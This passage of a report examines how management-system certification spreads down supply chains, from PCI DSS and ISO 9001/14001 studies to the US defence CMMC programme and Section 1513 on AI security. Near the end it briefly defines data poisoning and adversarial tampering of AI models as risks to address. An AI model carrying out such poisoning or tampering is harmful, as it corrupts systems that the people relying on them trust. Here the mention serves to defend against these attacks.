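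These provisions do not mention a certificate from the developer. The integrator may leave out A.10.3 if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability, though clause 8.1 would still apply. Manimbo and Sigman explain that an integrator that depends on a developer for part of a control may share the responsibility with the developer or carve it out, and should assess the arrangement through its third-party risk process. The developer's certificate would be convenient evidence for that assessment, as would its test results or a well-documented review.

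The standard can, however, help pass on a requirement that comes from outside it. A certified firm has to identify its customers' requirements, among which the guidance includes contractual ones, and decide which of them its management system will address. If the hospital's contract obliged the integrator to use only certified hosts, the integrator would have good reason to build that rule into its management system, and its auditor could then check whether it had complied.

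### PCI DSS: prove the part you do for others

Requirement 12.8 of PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard, requires a company that handles card data to supervise its service providers. According to *How is an entity's PCI DSS compliance impacted*, from PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, the company must investigate a provider before relying on it, sign suitable agreements, record which party is responsible for each requirement, and check the provider's compliance status at least once a year. The provider does not have to be compliant, so the company would meet Requirement 12.8 even if every yearly check found that it was not.

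The rule becomes much stricter when the provider does something that the standard requires of its customer. Suppose the hospital takes card payments and hires a firm to run its network security. If that firm cannot show that it meets the standard's requirements for network security, the hospital fails them too. The provider, which PCI SSC calls a third-party service provider (TPSP), must then supply proof. PCI SSC's *What evidence is a TPSP expected to provide to customers* allows it to show an Attestation of Compliance from its own assessment or to give the customer's assessor specific evidence for each relevant requirement. PCI SSC's *How are third-party service providers (TPSPs) expected to demonstrate PCI DSS compliance* rules out the short self-assessment designed for shops.

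A provider with 200 customers would have to satisfy up to 200 assessors if it supplied evidence case by case. If it undergoes its own assessment, it can send the same document to every customer. PCI SSC's *If an entity uses a third-party service provider* explains that the customers' assessors then need not visit the provider to test the requirements it covers again. The standard allows either approach, but a provider with many customers has a strong financial reason to undergo an assessment. Card brands and the banks that handle merchants' payments can also order one.

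Each company is responsible for supervising its own direct suppliers. If the hospital's provider uses another provider, the first must manage and monitor the second, according to guidance reproduced by WithPCI. The hospital should know that the second provider exists, but it is not responsible for supervising it.

| | Duty towards suppliers | Must the supplier hold a certificate or report? | Why the chain may continue anyway |
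|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Assess and manage vendor risk | No | After a carve-out, customers want the supplier's own report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Control outside services and, unless it justifies an exclusion, run a process for suppliers | No | A certificate is convenient evidence for the auditor |
| PCI DSS | Check compliance status at least yearly | No, but a supplier that meets a requirement for its customer must prove it | One assessment is cheaper than satisfying every customer's assessor |

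### A simple model of the spread

Since the standards leave the decision to the certified firm, the spread depends on how many suppliers it asks and how many agree. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let s be the number of uncertified suppliers that each newly certified firm has, a the share of them that it asks for a certificate, and y the share of those asked that comply. Each newly certified firm then brings in R others:

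R = s × a × y

If each certified firm has eight uncertified suppliers and asks a quarter of them to certify, and 60% of those asked comply, then R, the average number of new certifications each firm causes, is 8 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 1.2. Because R is above 1, each round of certification is larger than the one before, and the spread continues until uncertified firms start to run out. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections, which spread when each case causes more than one other.

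Suppose the firms share most of their suppliers, and five of the eight already hold a certificate because another customer asked earlier. Only three are new, so R falls to 3 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.45. Starting from 100 certified firms, the two cases develop as follows.

| Newly certified firms | R = 1.2 | R = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Round 1 | 120 | 45 |
| Round 2 | 144 | 20 |
| Round 3 | 173 | 9 |
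| Round 4 | 207 | 4 |

In the second case, each round adds fewer certified firms than the last, until the process stops. The total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45) times the starting number, or about 1.8 certified firms for each firm at the start, counting that firm. Buyers could still get many suppliers certified this way, but only by starting with many.

The supplier provisions affect a, the share of its uncertified suppliers that a firm asks to certify. With three new suppliers and 60% compliance (y), R passes 1 if firms ask more than about 56% of their uncertified suppliers. A standard that obliged them to ask every one would raise R to 1.8 if y stayed the same. But y would probably fall, because the rule would also reach small suppliers for which C is greater than V, and some of them would leave.

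### What the model leaves out

The model treats requests as separate events and holds y constant. A shared supplier lowers s, because it can become certified only once, but each further customer that asks raises the amount it stands to lose by refusing, so its chance of complying grows with the number of requests. Firms also differ a great deal, and a few large buyers with hundreds of suppliers may account for most of the spread.

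The model leaves out time as well. Sigman puts the first stage of an initial ISO/IEC 42001 audit at one or two days and the second at one to three weeks, but a firm has to build its management system before the audit, so a round could easily take most of a year. Meanwhile, some firms will let their certificates lapse, and others will certify for reasons unrelated to any customer. The model also counts a certificate for the appointment-reminder tool as a full success.

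The most serious omission is the shape of AI supply chains, which are short and meet at a few hosts and developers. An integrator's request reaches the largest firms in the chain at the first step, so certification can't spread through many rounds of new suppliers. If 100 newly certified integrators each have one host and one developer, their 200 supplier relationships might involve only ten different companies. Even if all ten were uncertified and all agreed to certify, the first round would add ten firms and R would be 0.1. Those ten may have many suppliers of their own, such as data-labelling companies, but only the ten can pass the request on to them.

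Those ten have a lot of business at stake. If each of the 100 integrators is worth $50,000 a year in margin to a host, V is $5 million, and a certificate costing $200,000 a year pays for itself if q is above 4%. But q may be below 4%, because an integrator that has built its product around one host or developer cannot easily leave.

Certifying those ten firms could also achieve more than a low R would suggest. A hospital cares whether the companies behind its assistant hold certificates, and one developer's certificate could count towards the products of all 100 integrators. If that certificate didn't cover the model the integrators use, all 100 would have the same gap.

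## How ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 spread through manufacturing

Manufacturers began asking suppliers for management-system certificates in the late 1980s, so researchers have had decades to study which suppliers complied. Most of their work concerns ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment. Older studies call ISO 9001 "ISO 9000", the name of its series. Until the end of 2000, a firm could certify against any of three standards in that series, and the older studies count all three together.

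Buyers were checking their suppliers' processes before ISO 9001 existed. In the 1980s, large manufacturers, particularly carmakers, moved from inspecting incoming parts to inspecting how suppliers made them (Castka and Corbett, *Management Systems Standards*, 2013). A supplier with several such customers went through a separate audit and kept a separate set of documents for each. ISO 9001 offered one outside audit that all of them could accept. The small integrator would likewise certify to avoid repeated audits and paperwork once enough hospitals accepted a single certificate.

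### Out of Europe

ISO 9000 was based partly on a British standard, BS 5750. British firms already held about 6,000 BS 5750 certificates when the first ISO 9000 certificates appeared in 1987, according to *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002). Its figures, and later ones in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice* (Neumayer and Perkins, 2004), come from ISO's survey of certifiers and show how quickly certification spread to the rest of the world.

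| ISO 9000 certificates | World | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 46,571 | 28,096 | 2,059 | 35 |
| December 1998 | 271,847 | 58,963 | 24,987 | 8,245 |
| December 2001 | 510,616 | 66,760 | 37,026 | 57,783 |

British firms' share of certificates fell from six in ten in 1993 to about one in eight in 2001, although the number they held more than doubled. By December 2003 there were more than 560,000 certified sites in 152 countries. Castka and Corbett count over 1.1 million certified organisations in more than 180 countries by December 2012, and over 280,000 with ISO 14001, which ISO first issued in 1996. These totals are approximate, and ISO warned that an early survey might include some double counting and undercounting.

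*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) tested a popular explanation for how the standard spread. According to this explanation, European firms were the first to seek certification in large numbers, and they then required it of their suppliers, including those abroad. Many other firms in the suppliers' countries then adopted the standard, including firms that did not export to Europe.

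Suppose a German pump maker gets certified and tells its Malaysian gasket supplier to do the same. The gasket maker may then ask a local rubber company for a certificate, and a rival that sells gaskets only in Malaysia may get one to avoid looking worse. Certification could keep spreading in Malaysia without further demand from Germany.

Corbett identified four conditions that must all hold for the explanation to be right, and tested a hypothesis for each on survey data from more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with the explanation. Corbett concluded that part of the worldwide spread had moved upstream, from buyers to suppliers, and that firms exporting to a country may also be adopting its management practices.

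This is the most direct evidence for a cascade across borders, because it comes from individual firms rather than national totals. But "part" could mean a large share or a small one, and customers were not the only source of pressure. In 1989 the European Community began to build ISO 9000 into its product approval system, which let manufacturers use a certificate to help show that they met its rules. A foreign exporter could therefore have sought certification for regulatory reasons without any customer asking. Still, Guler and colleagues cite a 1991 survey in which more than half of the large firms questioned in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland required certified supplies.

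The first few years of a standard's spread are the least understood. Castka and Corbett note that researchers have little formal knowledge of this period, when decisions by a few large firms or governments can have an outsize influence on what follows. This makes it harder to draw lessons from ISO 9001 for a new standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

### Trade, governments and imitation

Several teams have compared countries to find out why certification spread faster in some than in others. Guler and colleagues studied 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. To measure a country's trade ties, they took the number of certificates in each of its trading partners, multiplied it by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade, and added up the results. A thousand British certificates would add 250 to the score of a country that does half its trade with Britain, but only 10 to the score of one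 that does a tenth of its trade there.

Guler and colleagues' estimates imply that a trade score 10% higher goes with about 7% more certificates the following year. A 10% increase in foreign investment relative to the economy goes with nearly 4% more, and the same increase in government spending with about 4.5% more. Imitation had the smallest effect, about 1.4%. They inferred imitation from the similarity between countries' imports and exports, reasoning that firms selling the same goods would copy one another to avoid losing customers.

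The effects of trade ties and foreign investment were also the most robust when the team tried a simpler statistical method, under which the effects of government spending and imitation were no longer statistically significant. One weakness of the trade score is that it rises whenever certificates multiply around the world. Adding it to the model removed most of the apparent steady upward trend over time. Trade may explain that trend, or the two may be hard to tell apart.

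Neumayer and Perkins extended the comparison to 130 countries and the years 1995 to 2001, and allowed for the number of certificates each country already had. Countries had more certificates if they exported more to the European Union and Japan, relative to the size of their economies, or had received more foreign investment. Countries with more telephone lines, a larger manufacturing sector or a longer period under European colonial rule also had more certificates.

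Unlike Guler and colleagues, Neumayer and Perkins found no sign that a larger state role in the economy promoted certification. Guler and colleagues measured that role by total government consumption, which includes spending on schools and hospitals, while Neumayer and Perkins used an index that also covered state ownership of businesses. Neither measure captures how many public contracts required a certificate, so the disagreement is little help in judging whether governments can spread a standard through their purchasing.

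*A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) compared how the two standards spread across 56 countries over nine years. ISO 9001 spread mainly between neighbouring countries and between trading partners, while ISO 14001 spread faster, mainly between neighbouring countries and between culturally similar ones. Trade probably mattered more for ISO 9001 because faulty parts harm a buyer directly, whereas a buyer may never notice how a supplier handles its waste.

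| | Standard | Countries and years | Strongest channels | Government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guler and colleagues | ISO 9001 | 85, 1993–98 | Trade ties, then foreign investment | Positive, but sensitive to method |
| Neumayer and Perkins | ISO 9001 | 130, 1995–2001 | Exports to the EU and Japan, foreign investment and other international links | No positive effect |
| Albuquerque and colleagues | ISO 9001 | 56, nine years | Geography and trade | – |
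| Albuquerque and colleagues | ISO 14001 | 56, nine years | Geography and cultural similarity | – |

Certification may also cause some of the trade associated with it. *Diffusion of ISO 9000 Standards* (Grajek, 2004) found that certification increased exports between countries and that certified firms tended to trade more with each other than with uncertified firms. A later study, *International Standards and International Trade*, found that ISO 9001 acted as a trade barrier for countries with few certificates because of the cost of complying. A supplier in such a country faces the same choice as the small integrator, with an export market at stake.

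None of these comparisons can show that a customer's demand caused a particular firm to certify. Countries that trade a lot with Germany may have many certificates because German buyers insisted on them, or because their managers visited German factories and were impressed. Neumayer and Perkins suspect that buyers' insistence explains most of the effect of trade and foreign investment, since firms in surveys usually name customer requirements as their main reason for certifying.

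### The carmakers' demand

The American car industry can be studied more closely, because researchers know what the buyers demanded, by when, and which suppliers complied. In December 1998 Ford announced that it had certified all its plants to ISO 14001, a total of 140 facilities in 26 countries. The following September it extended the requirement to its suppliers. According to the announcement in The Auto Channel (1999), each had to certify at least one manufacturing site by the end of 2001 and every site that shipped products to Ford by 1 July 2003. IndustryWeek's *Ford Says Suppliers Must Be ISO 14001 Certified* put the number of suppliers affected at about 5,000.

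General Motors made a similar demand, with a deadline of 31 December 2002 according to *ISO 14001 Industry Mandates*, a page by PJR, a firm that sells certification. DaimlerChrysler's timing is less clear. After the other two announcements, Quality Digest reported that the company was still studying the idea, but *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2007) dates all three demands to 1999.

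The three companies also acted together through the Automotive Industry Action Group, a trade body they had founded, which wrote to all their suppliers that year to remind them of the deadline. Its programme manager said missing it could affect future orders. A Ford supplier without a certificate would lose Q1, Ford's preferred-supplier status. It could still supply Ford for the time being but would be less likely to win new business or keep what it had.

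Most suppliers were slow to get certified. Delmas and Montiel matched a database of North American car-parts plants with a register of certificates and found that 861 of 3,152 tier-one sites, or 27%, were certified by June 2003. Among American sites, the share was about 5% in 2000, 9% in 2001 and 21% in 2002. Sites that sold to the three carmakers had a higher rate than other sites, but the difference was not statistically significant.

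The demand may still have had an effect. Toyota gave preference to certified suppliers, and Nissan asked its own suppliers to set up environmental management systems by March 2003, so the comparison group was also under pressure. A plant with no contract from the three carmakers might also have certified in the hope of winning one. The data end just before Ford's final deadline, when the certification rate was still rising, and Delmas and Montiel acknowledge that more firms may have certified afterwards.

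Ford's *Environmental Performance*, a page on the company's supplier policy, reports that 100% of its Q1 production suppliers had certificates by 2006. Suppliers that missed the deadline were not eligible for Q1 status, so the figure could hardly have been lower. It does not show how many suppliers certified and how many dropped off the Q1 list, which matters because the two outcomes have different effects on the number of certified firms.

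The same carmakers had more success with a quality standard. In 1994 they published QS 9000, a version of ISO 9000 with extra requirements of their own, and 62% of the sites in the Delmas and Montiel sample had adopted it. QS 9000 had several more years to spread than ISO 14001, which accounts for some of the gap in adoption. But the carmakers had punished suppliers that failed to meet their ISO 9000 requirements, whereas Delmas and Montiel suggest that the threat over ISO 14001 may not have been credible enough. Suppliers also had good reason to believe that buyers would insist on quality, because a bad part can stop an assembly line.

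### Which suppliers complied

Delmas and Montiel expected that a supplier's dependence on its customers might make it either more or less likely to get certified. A plant that makes seats or brake parts for particular car models cannot easily sell its output elsewhere, so it has a lot to lose by refusing. But its customers also know it well, so they have less need of a certificate to learn how it operates.

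Dependence mattered more. In 2002, suppliers of such specialised assemblies had an estimated 30% chance of being certified, compared with 23% for makers of more general products such as raw steel, paint and coatings. Plants were also less likely to certify if many competitors made the same parts or if a larger share of their customers were outside the car industry.

In the earlier inequality, qV > C, specialised plants had a high V because much of their business depended on the carmakers. They were probably also harder to replace, which should have lowered q, the chance that a carmaker would drop them. Their higher rate of certification suggests that the high V more than offset the lower q. The cost of certification, C, was also substantial. Published estimates at the time ranged from under $50,000 for a small firm to more than $200,000 for a large one, excluding any changes to the plant.

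Age had a larger effect. Plants belonging to companies founded in the previous six years had a 44% chance of being certified, compared with 25% for the rest. New suppliers have no track record, and Delmas and Montiel argue that a certificate was one of the few ways they could reassure customers. Older firms may also have been more reluctant to change their routines. But young companies made up only about 5% of the sample, so they added little to the total.

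Plants already certified for quality were more likely to add ISO 14001, which fits the savings that auditors report for AI firms that already hold ISO 27001. Plants with Japanese parent companies and American plants that had to report their toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxic Release Inventory, were also more likely to add it. Delmas and Montiel suggest that public scrutiny gave these plants another reason to certify. The estimated chance of certification was 66% for a young, specialised plant with all these characteristics and 14% for a plant with none of them. The published version of the study, Delmas and Montiel (2010), in *Greening the Supply Chain*, also lists certain more distant suppliers as more likely to comply.

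### Below the first tier

The carmakers' requirement applied only to tier-one suppliers, so Delmas and Montiel left tier-two plants out of their main analysis. Their totals still allow a rough estimate of certification further up the chain. About 25% of their initial 4,133 plants were certified, compared with 27% at tier one, so the certified share of the 981 plants they left out must have been between roughly 15% and 20%. Some of the 981 may have been tier-one plants with incomplete records, so the true gap between the tiers could be wider or narrower.

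Ford encouraged its suppliers to require environmental management systems of their own suppliers, but it did not oblige them to by contract, and its advice did not mention certificates. A tier-one supplier that followed the advice would have risked an argument with its steel or paint company, with no stated reward from Ford. The steel company had no Q1 status to lose if it refused.

The carmakers' experience also gives a value for y, the share of suppliers that comply when asked, which the previous section's model of spread had to assume. The invented example used 60%, but the carmakers got 27%. If 27% is a fair estimate, a certified firm has to ask about four uncertified suppliers to bring in one more. A medium-sized parts maker would probably get a lower rate from its own suppliers, because the carmakers were three of the largest buyers in the world. The rate might rise with more time,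 judging by Ford's later figures.

Some evidence suggests that certified firms favour certified suppliers. Smithers' *ISO 9001 Certification, ESG, the U.S., and Supply Chain Quality* summarises a 2018 survey of American firms by Scott Dellana and John Kros, who found that certified firms were more likely than others to use suppliers that held ISO 9001 or could obtain it. Smithers is a certifier, but it quotes the study at length. The finding does not show that these firms caused any supplier to certify, because they may have chosen suppliers that were already certified. The same selection could partly explain Grajek's finding that certified firms trade more with each other.

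Demand for certificates can also start in the middle of a supply chain and have little effect on firms closer to the consumer. Dellana and Kros found that American assembly manufacturers were much more likely to hold ISO 9001 than firms in distribution and retail. They suggest that final assemblers, not retailers, were asking suppliers to certify. An American toy maker might therefore hold a certificate because an industrial customer wanted one, even though the shops selling its toys never asked for one.

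This may help to explain why the United States had only 130 certificates per million people in 2001, compared with 1,135 in Britain and 1,379 in Australia. Many American firms adopted other quality programmes, such as Six Sigma, a statistical method for reducing defects. But those programmes do not give buyers the same standard document to request, and researchers find it harder to tell which firms have really adopted them. Certification was almost absent in some poorer countries, such as Bangladesh, which had 38 certified facilities in 2001.

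### When buyers succeed

Buyers seem to have more success getting suppliers certified when they agree on which standard to require, as the three carmakers did when they wrote QS 9000 together. In the retail chains that Dellana and Kros describe, no company near the consumer made a comparable demand.

Large, concentrated buyers also help certification spread, but the carmakers' slow progress with ISO 14001 shows that size is not enough. Their suppliers responded according to how much future business they had at stake. Certification therefore did not depend only on long relationships. Specialised suppliers with close ties to the carmakers complied more often, but so did newcomers with hardly any history who wanted a long relationship. Ford used suppliers' hope of future work by making Q1 status a condition for being considered for it.

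Buyers also need suppliers to believe they will enforce a requirement, though they may not have to drop many suppliers. A parts maker in 1999 could judge whether Ford would follow through from how the carmakers had treated suppliers that fell short on quality. Homroy and Rauf (2023), in *Climate Policies in Supply Chains*, found that suppliers adopted climate policies after their customers set targets for cutting emissions. The customers relied on bargaining power and did not replace enough suppliers to explain the change in policies, though the suppliers' emissions did not improve. An AI integrator seldom has that kind of power over the developer whose model it uses.

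## Cybersecurity certification in US defence contracting

Ford's requirement applied only to tier-one suppliers. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a cybersecurity requirement that federal regulations extend to every tier that handles the department's protected information. The programme, called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is the clearest case of a cascade that the law makes compulsory. In July 2026, eight months after the programme took effect, the department suspended the part that required outside certification.

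About 200,000 companies supply the US defence department, and roughly three-quarters of them are small, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Since 2016 the department has required contractors that hold sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements, but in 2019 its inspector general found that they did not meet them consistently. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check compliance, then simplified it after small firms complained about the cost.

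### The three levels

The level a firm needs depends on the information it handles. *Federal contract information* is non-public material that a firm receives or produces under a government contract. *Controlled unclassified information* is more sensitive, and a law or government policy requires or permits safeguards for it. Engineering drawings for a weapon part are a typical example.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses |
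|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled information | 110 | The firm itself or, if the information relates to defence, an outside assessment firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110 and 24 more | A government assessment centre, every three years |

At every level, a senior official of the firm must also affirm each year that it still complies. Firms attest to their own compliance at Level 1 and in the self-assessed version of Level 2, even though the programme is called a certification. The outside assessment firms need approval from The Cyber AB, a non-profit that the department has contracted to accredit them, and must themselves pass a Level 2 assessment by the government's centre.

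CMMC gives every firm at a given level the same list of requirements, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets a firm set its own thresholds. A Level 2 firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, according to the regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition. A firm without multi-factor authentication, for instance, loses five points. A firm can use the programme's 180-day grace period only if it scores at least 88 points and its remaining gaps are minor. *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm BDO, reports that the department's online system disables the submit button for self-assessments if the score is too low or a serious gap is open.

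A firm can reduce the work of certification by keeping controlled information on a small separate network and leaving the rest of its business out of the assessment. This is more defensible than certifying an appointment-reminder tool to win a contract for a messaging assistant, because the defence department wants to protect the information and the certificate covers every system that holds it.

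### Down through the tiers

Suppose a missile maker, the *prime contractor*, orders brackets from a machine shop, which sends them to another company for heat treatment. The subcontractor rule, section 170.23 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, determines what each company needs.

| Subcontractor handles | Prime contract requires | Subcontractor needs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Only federal contract information | Any level | Level 1, self-assessed |
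| Controlled information | Level 2, self-assessed | Level 2, self-assessed |
| Controlled information | Level 2, outside assessment | Level 2, outside assessment |
| Controlled information | Level 3 | Level 2, outside assessment |

If the machine shop passes controlled drawings to the heat-treatment company, both need Level 2, even though the heat-treatment company has no contract with the missile maker. If neither company handles protected information, the rule requires nothing of them. A subcontractor to a prime contractor at Level 3, the strictest level, needs only an outside assessment at Level 2.

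The department's 2024 programme rule in the Federal Register bars contracting officers from awarding or extending a contract, or exercising an option on one, if the contractor lacks a current result at the required level. Prime contractors must check a subcontractor's status before giving it work, according to Secureframe, a compliance-software company. A prime contractor therefore may not share controlled information with a subcontractor that lacks the required status, and must either keep the information out of the job or find another firm.

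Contractors sometimes cannot keep controlled information out of the drawings they send to specialist suppliers. At a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said that engineers cannot redact a drawing without removing details that the heat-treatment company needs. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* also reports her warning that the supply chain may lose such specialists if they cannot meet the requirements.

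A cloud host that handles controlled information for a contractor must meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, rather than CMMC. The contractor's own assessment covers other outside service providers that handle this information, such as a company running the contractor's computers. An integrator selling an AI product to the department would therefore have to find out which kind of provider its host is. The Cyber AB (2026) complains that contractors get too little guidance on making that distinction.

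### The roll-out and the shortage of assessors

CMMC began to enter contracts on 10 November 2025. In the first phase the department relied mainly on self-assessments. According to the National Law Review, outside certification at Level 2 was to become a general condition of award on 10 November 2026. Level 3 would follow a year later, with full implementation in November 2028.

Before the rules were final, MeriTalk's *DoD Expects More Companies to Need CMMC Level 2 Assessments* reported that David McKeown, the department's deputy chief information officer, expected about 80,000 firms to need Level 2, double an earlier estimate. In the counts that follow, the December figures come from GAO, the March figures from Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), which summarises a Cyber AB meeting, and the August figures from The Cyber AB.

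| | December 2025 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment firms | 92 | 103 | Over 110 |
| Certified assessors | 633 | – | Over 1,100 |
| Level 2 certificates | – | 1,074 | About 2,000 |

About 1.3% of the 80,000 firms held a certificate in March and 2.5% in August. Few contracts required one yet, so the low shares don't mean that suppliers were refusing to get certified. Assessors still had most of the firms left to assess.

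Certificates last three years, so 80,000 firms would need about 26,700 assessments a year. Each assessment requires at least three certified assessors. If every assessor in August had worked full time in a team of three, each team would have had to complete about 73 assessments a year. The pace between March and August was about 2,500 certificates a year, less than a tenth of the pace needed.

The shortage of assessors was easing, because their number rose by about three-quarters in eight months. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the end of 2028, though it has an interest in the programme's survival. It blames part of the delay on government background checks, which take several months per assessor. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the department needed thousands of third-party assessors rather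 than about 100, which is roughly the number of assessment firms.

GAO had warned of this problem in March. It found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, partly because officials regarded the supply as outside their control. They told GAO that they could waive the assessment requirement. GAO answered that waivers would not fix the shortage and that using many of them could defeat the purpose of the assessments. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

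### Prime contractors ask first

A prime contractor cannot deliver if its subcontractors are still waiting for an assessor, so it has a reason to ask for certification early. On 6 April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers at any tier that they must be certified if they receive controlled information and the prime contract requires it. It asked for proof by 30 July, more than three months before the department's own requirement was due to apply generally, and warned that suppliers that did not qualify would be excluded from the programme. L3Harris did not publish the notice, and these details come from Secureframe, which used a copy posted online.

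Lockheed Martin chose a milder method. Its suppliers report their CMMC status on a form, and those with Level 2, whether self-assessed or certified, skip a risk survey and receive a Green rating. In July the company made this its main cybersecurity form for all suppliers. Suppliers without Level 2 can still be considered but may have to answer more questions.

Some prime contractors require certification from more firms than the rule does. Secureframe reports that several industry groups complained to the department in August that officials had marked controlled information inconsistently or not at all. Because they were unsure what needed protection, the department and prime contractors applied blanket requirements to subcontractors, including some that would never handle such information. A blanket requirement also saves a prime contractor from having to work out which subcontractors will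 see which controlled information.

Certification can be expensive for a small supplier. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the November hearing that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay the assessor and fix any problems. That is about $67,000 a year over three years, before the cost of keeping the system running. The evidence that prime contractors overreach consists of complaints from firms and trade groups that want lighter rules, and these complaints don't establish how common overreach is.

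### The suspension

On 13 July 2026, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, suspended the move to the second phase and all later milestones, and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. Davies said in a Department of War announcement that the requirements were "creating prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. According to BDO's summary of the department's reasoning, small firms were also leaving defence work, and the department wanted to buy new equipment faster. The department also cited a shortage of assessment firms, since roughly 100 were approved and more than 120,000 small businesses were affected.

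The cost figures came from the Small Business Administration, the federal agency for small firms, which estimated about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment. Self-assessment still costs a small firm about two-thirds as much, presumably because it must do most of the same security work either way. The department's earlier estimate of $104,670 covered only the assessment. The Cyber AB likewise says that the largest expense is meeting the 110 requirements, which the suspension did not remove.

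The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* allows its buyers to require a self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2, but not an outside or Level 3 assessment. Buyers must delete requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from open tenders, and from existing contracts at the next renewal option or routine amendment. Contractors must still meet the security requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and affirm their compliance every year, and the government still carries out some assessments of its own. Contractors must also still pass requirements down to subcontractors, but for now subcontractors have to sign a statement of their own compliance instead of obtaining a certificate.

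The Cyber AB argues that the department has already tried self-assessment and that it failed. It says its own first self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside ones that followed, and that security staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB depends on outside certification for its role, but the 2019 inspection and a recent settlement support its argument. In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly made false claims while failing to meet its contracts' cybersecurity requirements. Government assessors had scored it at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110.

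The settlement shows that a contractor that signs a false self-assessment risks a government lawsuit under the False Claims Act as well as the loss of the contract. A single settlement is not enough to estimate how many self-assessments are wrong.

### After the suspension

The department withdrew its requirement for an outside assessment, but prime contractors could keep theirs. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) advised them to check whether their subcontracts still included the requirement. Three days after the announcement, Elbit Systems of America told suppliers that such requirements might still apply and that they should ask their Elbit buyer before cancelling an assessment.

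The assessment company Redspin surveyed defence contractors that summer. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 23.3% of the prime contractors surveyed were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors and 39.5% had not decided. The rest, just over a third, were apparently keeping them. Among subcontractors, 76.6% had heard nothing from their prime contractor about the pause. The survey may overstate how firmly prime contractors kept their requirements, because Redspin sells CMMC assessments and contractors already committed to certification may have been more inclined to answer.

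A department memo of 3 September made the suspension binding by directing contracting officers to follow revised purchasing rules in place of the CMMC rule, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that by then the task force had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause. Davies wanted a more dynamic programme that relied less on assessments at a single point in time.

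The Cyber AB agrees that contractors are discouraged from improving their security because they have to pay for another complete assessment after any significant change to a certified network. It proposes assessing only the change, and giving credit for security certificates that a firm already holds. It would also reduce the minimum team from three assessors to two, which on the August figures would raise the possible number of teams from about 370 to 550.

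The task force has since set out short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Lattie told the November hearing that the task force had found clearer marking of controlled information to be the best way to reduce the number of firms facing the cost. Clearer marking would address the blanket demands without lowering the standard for firms that do handle such information.

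The pause was still in force at the time of the hearing. Soon afterwards President Trump chose Davies as acting national cyber director, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that it was unclear whether Davies would keep the defence post. The rest of the government may not adopt outside certification either. A rule proposed in June would extend protections for controlled information to nearly every federal contractor, but contractors would attest to their own compliance.

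### Section 1513 and AI suppliers

While the department was still rolling CMMC out, Congress decided to extend it to AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 orders the department to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, and to build that framework into its purchasing rules and CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the risks it must address:

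- weaknesses in the supply chain, such as *data poisoning*, in which attackers contaminate the data used to train a model so that it misclassifies information, gives biased answers or contains hidden flaws;
- adversarial tampering, in which attackers deliberately compromise hardware, software, data or processes;
- accidental exposure of sensitive data through mistakes in configuration, handling or access.

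The framework would concentrate on highly capable systems, which are likely to attract the most serious attackers. It would protect the model's source code and *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training), along with the data, methods and software behind it. This goes well beyond CMMC, which protects information that belongs to the government or that a firm holds on its behalf. A commercial model's weights would not normally count as such information, so CMMC could require a developer to protect a military customer's documents but not the model itself.

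Section 1513 applies to companies that contract with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI, so it covers developers, hosts and integrators that sell to the department directly. If an integrator holds the only contract, its developer and host are covered only if the new rules flow down to them. CMMC's subcontractor rule could serve as a model, but it would have to apply to firms that supply or run the AI instead of those that handle government information.

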